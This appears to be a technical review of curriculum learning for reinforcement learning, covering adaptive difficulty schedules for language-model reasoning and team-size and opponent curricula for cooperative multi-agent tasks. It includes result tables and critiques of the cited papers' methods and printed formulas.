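If we know roughly how hard each problem is, we can avoid generating attempts only to discard them. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for doing this called AdaRFT.

1. Before training, a separate model tries every problem 128 times. A problem's difficulty is the percentage of failures.
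2. At each step, the model in training gets the 1,024 problems whose difficulty is closest to a target T, which starts at 0.
3. The scheduler takes the average reward R on those problems and changes the target to T + 50 tanh(2(R − 0.5)), within the range of difficulties in the data.

The target rises by 19 points if the model solves 70% of the problems and falls by 10 if it solves 40%. The tanh function flattens out for large values, so the target cannot move more than 38 points at once. Over time, the model should solve about half the problems.

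Shi and colleagues used PPO to train two models on three sets of 10,000 problems. They compared AdaRFT with random order and with a fixed schedule that raised difficulty linearly. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six mathematics tests after 100 steps.

| Model and training problems | Random | Fixed timetable | AdaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, mostly hard | 37.4 | 37.2 | 40.5 |
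| 1.5 billion parameters, evenly spread | 37.2 | 37.3 | 41.1 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, mostly easy | 38.5 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| 7 billion parameters, mostly hard | 44.2 | 45.5 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion parameters, evenly spread | 44.7 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| 7 billion parameters, mostly easy | 45.1 | 43.5 | 45.9 |

AdaRFT came first in all six comparisons. With random order, the models needed 27% to 72% more steps to match the accuracy that AdaRFT had reached partway through training. Each result comes from a single run, but AdaRFT is unlikely to have come first in all six by luck.

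The computation needed to score the problems is a bigger concern. Trying 10,000 problems 128 times each takes 1.28 million attempts, while training takes about 102,000 if the model makes one attempt per problem, as in the published algorithm. For anyone who trains only once, the scoring would probably take far more computation than the curriculum saves. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their speedup excludes the scoring, and point out that many training runs can share the scores. They also had GPT-4o rate the problems from 1 to 5, which takes much less computation. The resulting curriculum still beat random order, though by less.

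### A bandit over categories

*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a bandit to choose between categories of problems. The method requires only a category label for each problem, such as its difficulty level. The bandit's reward is the average absolute value of the advantages, which training already computes, whereas the earlier teacher-student method used the change in the learner's score.

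With success rate p, a right answer has an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)), and a wrong one has an advantage of size p/√(p(1 − p)). Weighting these by how often they occur gives

2p(1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p)).

This is highest at p = 1/2, like learnability, but it falls more slowly on either side. At p = 0.1 it is still 60% of its maximum, while learnability is at 36% of its own. But the formula assumes a large group of attempts. At p = 0.01 it gives 0.20, while the true average with eight attempts is about 0.05, because most groups contain no success.

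As in the teacher-student method, the bandit keeps a running average Q(c) of its reward for each category c. It picks categories with probability proportional to exp(Q(c)/τ), where a larger τ spreads the choices more evenly. Suppose the model solves 90% of the easy problems, 50% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones, so the bandit's rewards are 0.6, 1 and 0.6. With τ = 1, the medium problems get 43% of the training, and with τ = 0.2 they get 79%.

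Chen and colleagues trained two models on three kinds of puzzle and on competition mathematics. For the puzzles, they tested the models on a harder level than any in training. The numbers are the share of problems solved.

| Test | Model size (billions) | Random | Easy to hard | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a number by arithmetic | 3 | 0.479 | 0.321 | 0.542 |
| Logic puzzles | 3 | 0.285 | 0.329 | 0.345 |
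| Number patterns | 3 | 0.313 | 0.363 | 0.381 |
| AIME 2024 | 3 | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.100 |
| Reaching a number by arithmetic | 7 | 0.566 | 0.442 | 0.555 |
| Logic puzzles | 7 | 0.321 | 0.311 | 0.355 |
| Number patterns | 7 | 0.436 | 0.428 | 0.418 |
| AIME 2024 | 7 | 0.138 | 0.150 | 0.175 |

The bandit clearly helped the smaller model on the puzzles. With the larger model, it did worse than random order on two of the three kinds of puzzle. Its lead on AIME is about one problem out of 30, though it looks large as a percentage.

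A bandit can also balance different kinds of problem. When Chen and colleagues trained the smaller model on all three puzzles together in random order, its accuracy on the harder arithmetic puzzles collapsed midway through training, but it stayed stable with the bandit. On the harder number patterns, the bandit raised accuracy from 0.251 to 0.327.

### Problem generators with adjustable difficulty

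A fixed collection of problems eventually becomes too easy. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with 400 programs that generate new problems and check the answers. People wrote these programs, whereas in some other methods the model generates its own problems. One program generates lists of numbers for the model to sort, and the lists get longer as the difficulty level rises.

Each generator has its own range of difficulty levels, which starts with only the easiest. The scheduler draws new problems evenly from all levels in the range. Once the model has made enough attempts at the top level, the scheduler adds the next level if the model's accuracy at the top level is at least 90%. After the range reaches a set width, the scheduler drops the lowest level each time it adds a new one.

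Zeng and colleagues compared adaptive difficulty ranges with fixed ones. A model trained only on the two easiest levels of sorting or multiplication soon mastered them and stopped learning. A model trained on levels 0 to 100 kept learning, but only a small share of the problems gave any training signal. They then trained four models on 256 problem generators at once and tested them on 50 others. All four did better when trained with adaptive ranges than with levels 0 to 20.

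This is good evidence for matching difficulty to the model, but weak evidence on whether the order of problems matters. After 400 steps, no adaptive range had gone above level 12, so 38% of the problems in the fixed range, those at levels 13 to 20, were harder than any in the adaptive runs. Testing the effect of order would require shuffling the problems from an adaptive run and training a new model on them.

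Zeng and colleagues applied RLVE to a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving on its original training problems. About 1,100 GPU-hours of RLVE raised its average score on six tests by 3.37 percentage points, while continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU-hours raised it by 0.49 points. But RLVE also used different problems, and Zeng and colleagues found that adding more kinds of problem generator improves results by itself, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from adjusting the difficulty.

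### A fixed order against a random one

The easiest curriculum to apply to language models is also the oldest, in which we sort the problems once and train on them in stages. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar and colleagues propose an easy-to-hard schedule and report that models learned tasks they had initially failed, with fewer samples than direct training.

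Fixed schedules have done less well in other researchers' comparisons. Shi and colleagues tested a schedule modelled partly on Parashar's work, and it beat random order in two of six cases. Chen and colleagues found that easy-to-hard order beat random order in three of eight. Both groups were promoting adaptive methods and may not have tried very hard to find a good fixed schedule, but these results are still discouraging.

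Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, had no method of their own to promote and tested order more directly. They trained six models, with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, on three kinds of generated problem:

- arithmetic stories that take several steps, each building on the one before;
- arithmetic stories that combine many facts in a single step;
- puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

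The difficulty was the number of steps, facts or characters. The models trained on the lower levels and were then tested on higher ones they had never seen. In the first kind of story, for example, they trained on one to five steps and were tested on up to 18.

Mordig and colleagues compared five schedules with the same number of updates. One used random order. Two went through the difficulty levels one at a time, from easiest to hardest or from hardest to easiest. The other two started with only the easiest or only the hardest level and gradually added the rest. No schedule was consistently better than random order, whether the models learned from rewards or from worked solutions. The length of the models' answers hardly changed either.

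Here are the results for three of the models on the hardest unseen stories, after training with GRPO. The curriculum went up one level at a time.

| Model | Problems | Before training | Random | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11 to 18 steps | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11 to 18 steps | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 11 to 18 steps | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 to 19 facts | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
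| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 to 19 facts | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16 to 19 facts | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The order of training made almost no difference, even in cases where training itself had a very large effect. Forgetting doesn't explain this, because the smallest Llama model still solved 98% of the one-step stories after finishing on five-step stories, the same as with random order.

Mordig and colleagues compared accuracy only at the end of training, so they would have missed a curriculum that reached the same accuracy sooner. They also tested only fixed schedules. Their results therefore don't contradict the finding that AdaRFT saves training steps, but they make it hard to believe that easy-to-hard order teaches a model to reason better.

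The effect of order also varied between models when Jia and colleagues sorted mathematics problems by perplexity. Easy-first order beat hard-first order in all ten comparisons for two of their models, but in only one of five for the third. They used supervised fine-tuning, so their study can't show whether order helps when rewards are sparse.

### When the model almost never succeeds

The results from Mordig and colleagues count against the explanation that order matters when the model almost never solves the target problems and matters little when it already solves some. This explanation might reconcile the results above, and the theory of sparse rewards makes it plausible.

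Before training, the smallest Llama model solved 4% of the stories with ten facts, the hardest it would train on, and none of those with 16 to 19. After training in random order, it solved 94% of the ten-fact stories and 53% of the longer ones. After training with the curriculum, it solved 94% and 52%. The order made almost no difference, even though the model could solve almost none of these stories at the start.

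The random mixture worked because it included stories with up to six facts, and the model already solved 59% of those. The model could therefore earn rewards from the first step, and what it learned carried over to longer stories. This is the implicit curriculum that Huang and colleagues described, in which a model learns the easy part of a mixture first without a schedule.

Training can fail without easy problems. Shi and colleagues trained a 7B-parameter model only on problems that their scoring model had failed at least 97% of the time. The 7B model received almost no reward for most of the run, and its accuracy stayed low. In Ran-Milo and colleagues' experiments with arithmetic equations, adding easier problems in random order greatly improved accuracy on the hard ones.

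If practice on the problems a model can already solve transfers to the target, the benefit of choosing them first probably depends mostly on how many there are. If there are very few, choosing them first could help a lot. Suppose the model solves 1% of the problems, the easy ones, half the time and the other 99% once in 10,000 attempts. In a random batch of 512 problems with 16 attempts each, only about six will give a signal. A batch of easy problems would have about 86 times as many. If half the problems were easy, choosing them first could only double the number.

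AdaRFT's results fit this explanation fairly well. It beat random order by only 0.7 and 0.9 percentage points when most of the problems were easy, and by 2.2 to 3.9 points otherwise. With one run per setting, this evidence is only suggestive.

If the model can't solve any of the problems, reordering them won't help. It needs easier problems or some kind of assistance. Zhu and colleagues chose assistance for their image-based tasks, where the model at first succeeded in only about 13% of single-turn training tasks. Their curriculum provides written help with each image and withdraws it in stages, and the tasks get bigger within each stage.

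With the same environments and computing budget, the curriculum raised success on single-turn training tasks from 37.7% to 45.0%. In unfamiliar environments, success on single-turn tasks rose only from 21.0% to 22.1%, but the average score on multi-turn tasks rose from 12.2 to 16.8. Increasing only task size gave less than half of the overall improvement. The written help made more tasks solvable, which direct training could not do, so these gains don't show that the order itself mattered. A control that mixed tasks with and without help at random would separate the effect of the help from that of the order.

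## Cooperative teams: varying the number of agents and the task

When agents learn to work as a team, a curriculum can vary the number of agents as well as the task. Early methods started with a few agents and added more, and some of these methods trained large teams that direct training could not. But in some tasks small teams almost never earn a reward, and it works better to start with extra agents and then remove some.

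### What a team adds

Overcooked, a cooking game, is a common test for teams. Two cooks have to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it. Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026) built *MEAL*, a benchmark of randomly generated tasks based mainly on this game. Both cooks receive the same reward for each delivery. In the hardest kitchens, walls often separate the cooks, so they have to pass ingredients over a counter.

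When agents share a reward, it is hard to work out whose actions earned it, which is known as the credit assignment problem. If one cook makes the soup while the other wanders around, training makes the wandering more likely too, and the team can get stuck in a local optimum. Tomilin and colleagues saw teams in which one cook did everything and the other never found a role, because the first cook already earned enough reward that there was little pressure to change.

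As agents learn, they also change the problem their teammates face, which researchers call non-stationarity. Suppose one cook has learned to fetch onions because the other always brings the plates. If the second cook starts fetching onions too, the first cook's policy stops working, even though the kitchen hasn't changed. In a curriculum, a team's success rate on a task can therefore drop without the task getting harder.

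Each agent often sees only its own surroundings and has to choose an action without knowing what the others will do. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With six actions each, two cooks have 36 joint actions, and eight would have about 1.7 million.

Many methods respond with central training and separate execution. During training, the network that estimates values, called the critic, gets information about the whole team. In MADDPG, a widely used algorithm, agent i's critic is a function

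Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_N),

where x contains everyone's observations and a_1 to a_N are everyone's actions. Since the critic takes the second cook's action as an input, a change in that cook's behaviour no longer looks like a change in the kitchen. Each policy uses only its own agent's observations, so the agents can act without the critic once training ends. MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, also has a critic that sees the full state.

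### Networks for a changing number of agents

Team size is a natural difficulty setting because it is a single number and strongly affects how hard coordination is. But each added agent gives the others more to observe, and an ordinary neural network needs an input of fixed length.

The simplest solution is to reserve space for the largest team and fill the unused part with zeros. In *From Few to More*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) instead process each visible agent with the same small network and combine the outputs by sum, mean or maximum. Three identical teammates give the same mean and maximum as one, but three times the sum, so only the sum preserves their number. The sum worked best in their tests on the strategy game StarCraft II, though the maximum did better with some algorithms in a second game.

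Another solution is attention, which takes a weighted average,

v_i = Σ_{j≠i} α_ij f(o_j, a_j).

Here f turns agent j's observation and action into a list of numbers. The weights α_ij add up to 1, and the network learns to give more weight to agents that matter more to agent i.

A new agent also needs a policy. If all the agents share one set of network weights, it can use the policy the others have learned. If each agent has its own network, the designer can copy an existing one and train the copy separately.

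### From few agents to many

Wang and colleagues tested their method, DyMA-CL, on StarCraft II battles between equal armies. The agents fought 5 against 5, then 10 against 10 and finally 15 against 15. Skills should carry over to the larger battles because an agent usually sees only a few others and the armies shrink as soldiers die, so its situation often resembles a small battle.

They compared three ways to pass on what the agents had learned. One reused stored experience from the smaller battles, another penalised the new policy for departing from the old ones, and the third, which worked best, continued training the old network. When the agents learned independently, the curriculum raised their win rate in the largest battle, whereas agents trained directly on that battle never won, even with 7.5 million steps, the same total as the whole curriculum.

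In the second game, MAgent, the armies grew from 10 soldiers each to 50. With one learning algorithm, agents trained through the curriculum killed all 50 enemies and kept 20 of their own soldiers alive on average. Without the curriculum, they killed 32 and had 0.5 survivors. With PPO, they killed 38 enemies after the curriculum and 1 without it. Wang and colleagues designed the schedules by hand and found that performance depended heavily on the schedule.

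Agents that do well in a small team may not adapt best to a large one. *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Long, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by training several teams at once.

1. Train K small teams separately.
2. Double the team size by joining the teams in pairs, including each team with a copy of itself.
3. Train all the combined teams.
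4. Keep the best K and return to step 2.

Long and colleagues used K = 3, which gives six possible pairs, for a cooperative game in which agents spread out to occupy food locations. They increased the team from 3 agents to 24, and their method did clearly better than direct training. They also tried a game with sheep and wolves, where they could compare different flocks against the same wolves. With 24 sheep and 16 wolves, their sheep earned about ten times as much reward as the best sheep trained without a curriculum. With 6 sheep and 4 wolves, copying every agent without selecting among teams did no better than direct training, but it had a growing advantage in larger games.

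Selection takes much more computation. In the food game, training one team through all the stages takes 110,000 episodes, but training every candidate team takes 510,000. Long and colleagues say the other methods had as many accumulated episodes as theirs, but they list the same number of episodes per stage with and without selection, which suggests they did not count the parallel teams. If so, selection had more than four times the training, and a fairer test would give direct training several attempts and keep the best.

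### Making the task easier as well as the team smaller

In *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) vary both the number of agents and where everything starts. Their method, VACL, begins with a simple inequality. Let p be the distribution of all the tasks we care about, q the distribution of the current training tasks, and V the team's success rate on a task. Since x − 1 ≥ log x,

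E_p[V] ≥ E_q[V] + E_q[V log(p/q)].

Training the policy increases the first term on the right, and changing the training tasks increases the second. If the team has mastered every current task, so that V = 1 on all of them, the second term is minus the KL divergence of q from p. The best way to increase it is then to spread the training over more of the target tasks.

The practical algorithm is an approximation of this idea.

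1. Start with a small team and easy tasks, such as having an agent close to each place that the team must reach.
2. Train the team, and label tasks as solved, active or unsolved according to its success rate.
3. Take the tasks that the team has just solved and create new ones by moving their starting positions or goals away from those of other solved tasks, with some random noise.
4. Discard any new task that is impossible to set up, for example because an agent would start inside a wall.
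5. Gradually mix in tasks with a larger team until they make up all the training.

Chen and colleagues tested most of these choices separately. When they switched to the larger team all at once, performance dropped sharply. When they created new tasks with random noise alone, the team failed in a room where agents had to pass through narrow gaps. In the same room, coverage of the goals fell from 97% to zero when the researchers didn't discard impossible tasks.

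The best-known test was Simple Spread, in which a team has to cover as many landmarks as it has agents. The team got a positive reward only when it covered all of them. A team of 100 trained with VACL covered 98% of the landmarks, compared with 89% for an earlier method that used a much more frequent reward. With 24 agents, VACL covered 97.6% and Long and colleagues' method covered 56.8%. The second comparison is less direct because VACL trained one shared policy, while Long and colleagues' method trained a separate policy for each agent.

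On Simple Spread, Chen and colleagues also trained a team that grew from four agents to eight but always started from random positions. It made little progress because it rarely got a reward. The easier starting positions therefore seem to have been essential, much like starting close to the goal in a maze.

In another task, agents had to lock boxes and return to where they started. With two agents and two boxes, VACL succeeded 97.3% of the time and the best other method 5.0%, with the same number of steps. Chen and colleagues then increased both numbers to four, and found that adding the agents first worked much better than adding the boxes first. This result makes sense if four agents with two boxes have an easier job than two agents with four, but contradicts the idea that more agents always make a task harder.

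### When a smaller team has the harder task

Simple Spread gets easier with more agents if the number of landmarks stays the same. With eight landmarks, 20 agents can cover most of them almost by chance, while eight agents have to take one each. In *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum*, Zhao, Li and Pajarinen (2025) used this version to show that training with few agents first and adding more can be the wrong order. Their target task had eight agents, which received a reward only while they covered at least four landmarks.

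A simple calculation shows how much team size matters. The second column of the table assumes that each agent wanders and is on a random landmark a tenth of the time. The other columns assume that each agent has learned to go to a landmark but picks one at random.

| Agents | Chance of covering at least four while wandering | Average landmarks covered when picking at random | Chance that an agent is alone on its landmark |
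|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.05% | 4.4 | 51% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 5.3 | 39% |
| 20 | 7% | 7.4 | 8% |

At the start of training, a team of 20 agents gets a reward about 30 times as often as a team of eight, so it has much more to learn from. But once the agents can find landmarks, the larger team is less useful for training. Removing one of its 20 agents would leave the coverage unchanged 92% of the time, so the reward depends little on what any one agent does. In a team of eight, removing an agent would change the coverage much more often.

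In the XOR game, another of their tests, small teams have the easier task by contrast. Each of N players picks one of N actions, and the team gets a reward only if all the choices are different. Choosing at random, two players succeed half the time, while 20 players succeed about once in 43 million attempts.

Overcooked fits neither pattern. Tomilin and colleagues trained teams of one to five cooks on sequences of kitchens, then measured how much soup they delivered. A score of 1 equals the amount a single perfect cook could deliver.

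| Cooks | Easy kitchens | Medium kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

A second cook helps because the two can work in parallel, but beyond two or three, cooks get in each other's way. The scores reflect how well the team remembered earlier kitchens as well as how difficult learning was. Still, a designer could easily choose the wrong direction for a curriculum.

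### Letting the scheduler choose the team size

An automatic scheduler can avoid this guess. Zhao and colleagues first used self-paced reinforcement learning to set the number of agents. This method favours tasks with high returns until the average return reaches a threshold, then moves towards the target. They identified two flaws in using returns to set the number of agents.

The first flaw is noise, because each episode produces only one return, which depends heavily on luck when rewards are sparse. The second flaw is that seeking high returns can lead the scheduler to choose very large teams, which make credit assignment harder. In Simple Spread with unlimited agents, random movement would already earn the highest possible return, so the agents would have nothing to learn.

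They therefore replaced the return with value loss in the first phase and left the second phase unchanged. Every step of an episode contributes to the value loss, and very large teams should have a low value loss once their success is predictable.

The table shows performance on the target task averaged over all of training, so both fast learning and a good final result raise the score. The last four columns show results for StarCraft II battles, where the team received a reward only at the end, 1 for winning and −1 for losing.

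| Training | Simple Spread | XOR, 20 players | 5 vs 5 | 6 vs 6 | 7 vs 7 | 8 vs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed linear schedule | 0 | 26.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| VACL, adapted to choose team size | 24.4 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| ALP-GMM, which follows progress | 24.7 | 104.8 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Self-paced by return | 27.5 | 141.5 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
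| Self-paced by value loss | 33.4 | 143.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

Direct training scored zero on all six tasks, so varying the team size helped. The linear schedule went from few agents to many in Simple Spread and the XOR game. It failed completely in Simple Spread, where it began with the teams least likely to get a reward. In the XOR game it found the best policy, but slowly.

Value loss had the highest or joint highest average in every task, but it did not significantly beat self-pacing by return in the XOR game (p = 0.84) or the 5 vs 5 battle (p = 0.42). It also did not significantly beat ALP-GMM in the 5 vs 5 (p = 0.72) and 6 vs 6 (p = 0.45) battles. It beat self-pacing by return by a large margin in the three bigger battles, where self-pacing by return did even worse than the linear schedule. In Simple Spread, ALP-GMM earned the highest returns in training because it kept choosing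 teams of more than 14, but this advantage did not fully carry over to the team of eight.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that value loss is a more reliable score than episode returns because it had a lower standard deviation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two quantities are on different scales. A score is reliable if its noise is small compared with how much it differs between team sizes. The results in the larger battles support their method better.

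The scheduler also needs a threshold for the average return. Zhao and colleagues usually set it to about 80% of the return they expected on the target task. In the 5 vs 5 battle, where final performance was around 0.8, they chose 0.6. Someone with a new, unsolved task wouldn't know what return to expect, but the exact threshold didn't seem to matter much in the two battles where the team varied it.

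Starting from a larger team could help even without a schedule. In an earlier draft of their paper, Zhao and colleagues included a control, absent from the published version, that drew the team size at random. In Simple Spread, this control's teams averaged about 11 agents and it worked surprisingly well, though they still preferred the self-paced result. In a 10-player XOR game, random team sizes failed, while both self-paced methods and the linear schedule succeeded. Much of the benefit in Simple Spread therefore probably came from including larger teams. The XOR game gives better evidence that the order mattered.

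The curriculum also made little difference on two further tasks with frequent rewards, which fits the results for single agents.

### Changing the task while the team stays the same

A curriculum can also keep the number of agents fixed and change their surroundings. Tomilin and colleagues tried this with two cooking agents, which trained in five easy kitchens, then five medium ones, then five hard ones. The hard kitchens were larger and had more obstacles. The agents trained for 100 million steps in each kitchen. The comparison teams trained for the same amount of time, but in kitchens of only one difficulty.

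| Kitchens | One difficulty throughout | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, 6th to 10th in the sequence | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Hard, 11th to 15th in the sequence | 0.33 | 0.65 |

The curriculum almost doubled the score in the hard kitchens and made no clear difference in the medium ones. Even the gain in the hard kitchens is uncertain, because the 95% intervals (0.09 to 0.57 and 0.47 to 0.83) overlap. Sparse success is again the probable explanation, since cooks who start in a hard kitchen rarely complete a delivery, while cooks who have practised in easier ones can already make soup. However, no team trained in the same 15 kitchens in random order, so the effect of the order itself is unknown.

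These kitchens change for both cooks together, but agents in a team may need different amounts of help. *CCL* therefore adjusts each agent's part of a task separately. It keeps a collection of tasks and creates new ones by combining pairs. For each agent, a coin toss determines whether its goal stays put or moves in a direction given by the difference between the two tasks. One agent might get a more distant goal while its teammate keeps an easy one. The algorithm also reuses some old tasks in every round to reduce forgetting.

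To choose tasks, the method is supposed to favour those that the team solves about half the time. The published formula for a task with success rate r is

f = 1/(1 + e^(−2|r − 0.5|)).

But this formula equals 0.50 at a success rate of one half and 0.73 at a success rate of 0 or 1, so it gives the highest scores to tasks that the team always fails or always solves. The paper describes the opposite, so the formula is probably a misprint. Implementing it as written would produce the wrong curriculum.

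*CCL* reports better results than VACL on five cooperative tasks, over three runs each. On Simple Spread with four agents, CCL succeeded 99% of the time and VACL 90%. Their success rates were 99.1% and 95.4% on the task with two boxes, and 98.4% and 94.7% on one where an agent has to use a ramp to get over a wall. MAPPO without a curriculum succeeded at most about 2% of the time on any of the five. CCL's advantage over VACL is less certain than its advantage over direct training, because Chen and colleagues had themselves reported higher success rates for VACL. They reported 97.3% on the box task and 99.7% on the ramp task, and the ramp result is higher than CCL's. The setups may not have been identical, but the two methods are probably closer than the direct comparison suggests.

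## Scripted opponents whose strength follows the team's win rate

A curriculum for a team can also change only the strength of the enemy. *Curriculum Learning With Counterfactual Group Relative Policy Advantage For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes CL-MARL, which trains teams of soldiers in StarCraft II and changes the level of the game's built-in opponent as the team's results change. On several maps, CL-MARL won far more battles than QMIX, the algorithm it builds on. But it also adds a new method for credit assignment, and the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the curriculum. On some maps, the opponent's level may not affect how the enemy fights.

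### The StarCraft benchmark

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), released in 2019, is probably the most popular test for cooperative teams. Each agent controls one unit in a short battle. It sees only the units within a certain range, and at each step it can move in one of four directions, stop, or attack an enemy within reach. Most map names list the armies. In 27m_vs_30m, 27 marines face 30, and in 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 3 stalkers and 5 zealots face 3 stalkers and 6 zealots. Stalkers shoot from a distance and zealots fight at close range.

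*SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) describes the reward, which the whole team shares. The team gets points for damage, 10 more for each kill and 200 more for winning, and the total is scaled so that a perfect battle earns about 20. Even an untrained team therefore earns some reward, which weakens the usual argument for a curriculum, since that argument is strongest when the reward is sparse. But a team can do a lot of damage and still lose, so the reward can also lead it into a local optimum.

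Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) note in *SMACv2* that existing algorithms already won nearly every battle on most SMAC maps. Each map always had the same armies in the same starting positions, so the researchers trained teams whose soldiers knew only their own ID number and the current timestep. On 3s5z, where each side has 3 stalkers and 5 zealots, these teams did as well as teams that could see the battle. They also won often on 27m_vs_30m, though less often than teams that could see. A team can evidently do well on many maps by memorising a sequence of moves, so the researchers built SMACv2, which randomises the starting positions and the types of soldier.

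### Ten levels of opponent

The enemy soldiers follow a script, and StarCraft II's built-in opponent has ten difficulty levels. Researchers usually train and test at level 7. *AIR*, a 2024 paper on exploration, also uses level 7 and describes it as the highest. Jin and colleagues use the term "environmental meta-stationarity" for this practice, in which the opponent's strength stays the same throughout training even as the battle changes from moment to moment. They argue that teams trained this way overfit to one opponent and get stuck in local optima.

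CL-MARL uses the opponent's level as its difficulty measurer. Levels 1 to 7 run from very easy to what Jin and colleagues call elite. At the last three levels, the opponent cheats. It sees the whole map at level 8, gets extra resources at level 9, and has both advantages at level 10. The game's developer designed these levels for full matches, in which players gather resources and build armies. A SMAC battle has no economy, so the extra resources at level 9 probably make no difference.

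The other levels may make no difference either. Michalski and colleagues ran the same battles at several levels on three SMAC maps, with identical random seeds and the team's soldiers acting at random. The enemy behaved identically at each level, and the rewards agreed to at least ten decimal places. Nothing changed when they removed the built-in opponent altogether. They concluded that the enemy soldiers only follow an order in the map file to march to a certain point and attack whatever they meet.

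Jin and colleagues also used two of those three maps, MMM2 and 2c_vs_64zg. If the finding applies to their version of the game, CL-MARL's scheduler, FlexDiff, had no effect on the enemy on those two maps. It may not apply, because Michalski and colleagues tested the original SMAC, while Jin and colleagues say all their experiments used SMACv2. But the maps they list have the fixed armies of the original, so it is unclear how much their battles differed from the original's.

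In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, however, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) trained teams from scratch against levels 5 and 7 on three other maps, with five runs each, and the teams did significantly worse against level 5 than against level 7. They suggest that the levels suit human players and that a trained team may find different things difficult. The reversed order may be real on these maps, or the gap may be partly chance, since results varied a lot between runs. Either way, a higher level number does not necessarily mean a harder battle. CL-MARL starts at level 5, and Jin and colleagues also used one of the three maps, 3s5z, so their curriculum may have begun with the harder opponent on that map.

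One could easily check this before training by playing the same battles with the same random seeds at every level to see whether anything changes. Training a few teams at each level would then show which is hardest.

### How FlexDiff changes the level

Jin and colleagues chose fixed statistical rules for their scheduler, partly because a training run produces too few results for a scheduler to learn from. In the 2025 version of the paper, FlexDiff works as follows.

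1. At regular intervals, the team plays 32 test games against level 7. FlexDiff records the win rate w and the average reward r.
2. It takes the last 20 of these evaluations and calculates the average win rate. It counts the results as stable if the standard deviation of the win rates is below 0.08 and that of the rewards is below 10% of their average.
3. It fits a straight line through the 20 win rates. The slope β is the trend, or how much the win rate rises per evaluation.
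4. It measures whether the reward is speeding up or slowing down, using the last three evaluations: a_t = r_t − 2r_{t−1} + r_{t−2}.
5. It combines the trend and the acceleration into a running average called momentum:

m_t = 0.8m_{t−1} + 0.2 tanh(β + 0.5a_t).

6. It moves up one level if the average win rate is above an upper threshold, the results are stable and the momentum is above 0.2. It moves down one level if the momentum is below −0.2 and either the average win rate is below a lower threshold or a_t is below −0.05. Otherwise the level stays the same.

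The upper threshold for training level d is 0.5 + 0.03d, capped at 0.75. The lower threshold is 0.4 − 0.02d, with a minimum of 0.25.

| Training level | Average win rate needed to move up | Average win rate that allows a move down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.53 | below 0.38 |
| 5 (start) | above 0.65 | below 0.30 |
| 7 | above 0.71 | below 0.26 |
| 9 | above 0.75 | below 0.25 |

The wide gap between the thresholds should stop the level from switching back and forth. The window of 20 evaluations (640 games) also makes a false promotion unlikely, because the average win rate has a standard error of only 0.018 when the true rate is 0.70.

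The test games are always against level 7, whatever level the team is training at. A team at level 5 therefore has to win 65% of its games against level 7 before it can train against level 6. If level 7 is harder, this delays promotion until the team no longer needs the easier opponent. Until the team reaches level 7, FlexDiff also never measures how well it does against the opponent it is training with.

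### Checking the printed settings

Several of the printed settings can't work as described. Jin and colleagues set a threshold of 0.1 for the trend, to separate real improvement from small fluctuations. But a win rate can't rise that fast over 20 evaluations. The steepest possible line comes from ten evaluations with no wins followed by ten with only wins. If we number the evaluations from 0 to 19, their average is 9.5, and the slope is

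β = Σ(x − 9.5)w / Σ(x − 9.5)² = 50/665 ≈ 0.075.

The stability test lowers the limit further. If the win rates have a standard deviation below 0.08, the slope can't exceed 0.08 × √20/√665, or about 0.014. So a stable team can't have a trend above 0.1.

In the 2026 revision, Jin and colleagues defend a range of 0.05 to 0.15 for this threshold using the standard error of the slope. For 20 win rates with a standard deviation of 0.08, that standard error is 0.08/√665, or about 0.003, rather than 0.05. They also report that, of five thresholds tested in this range, 0.1 gave the best results, while 0.125 and 0.15 gave worse ones. But with the formulas as printed, no slope can exceed 0.1, so these three thresholds should have behaved identically, and the differences between them can only be due to chance.

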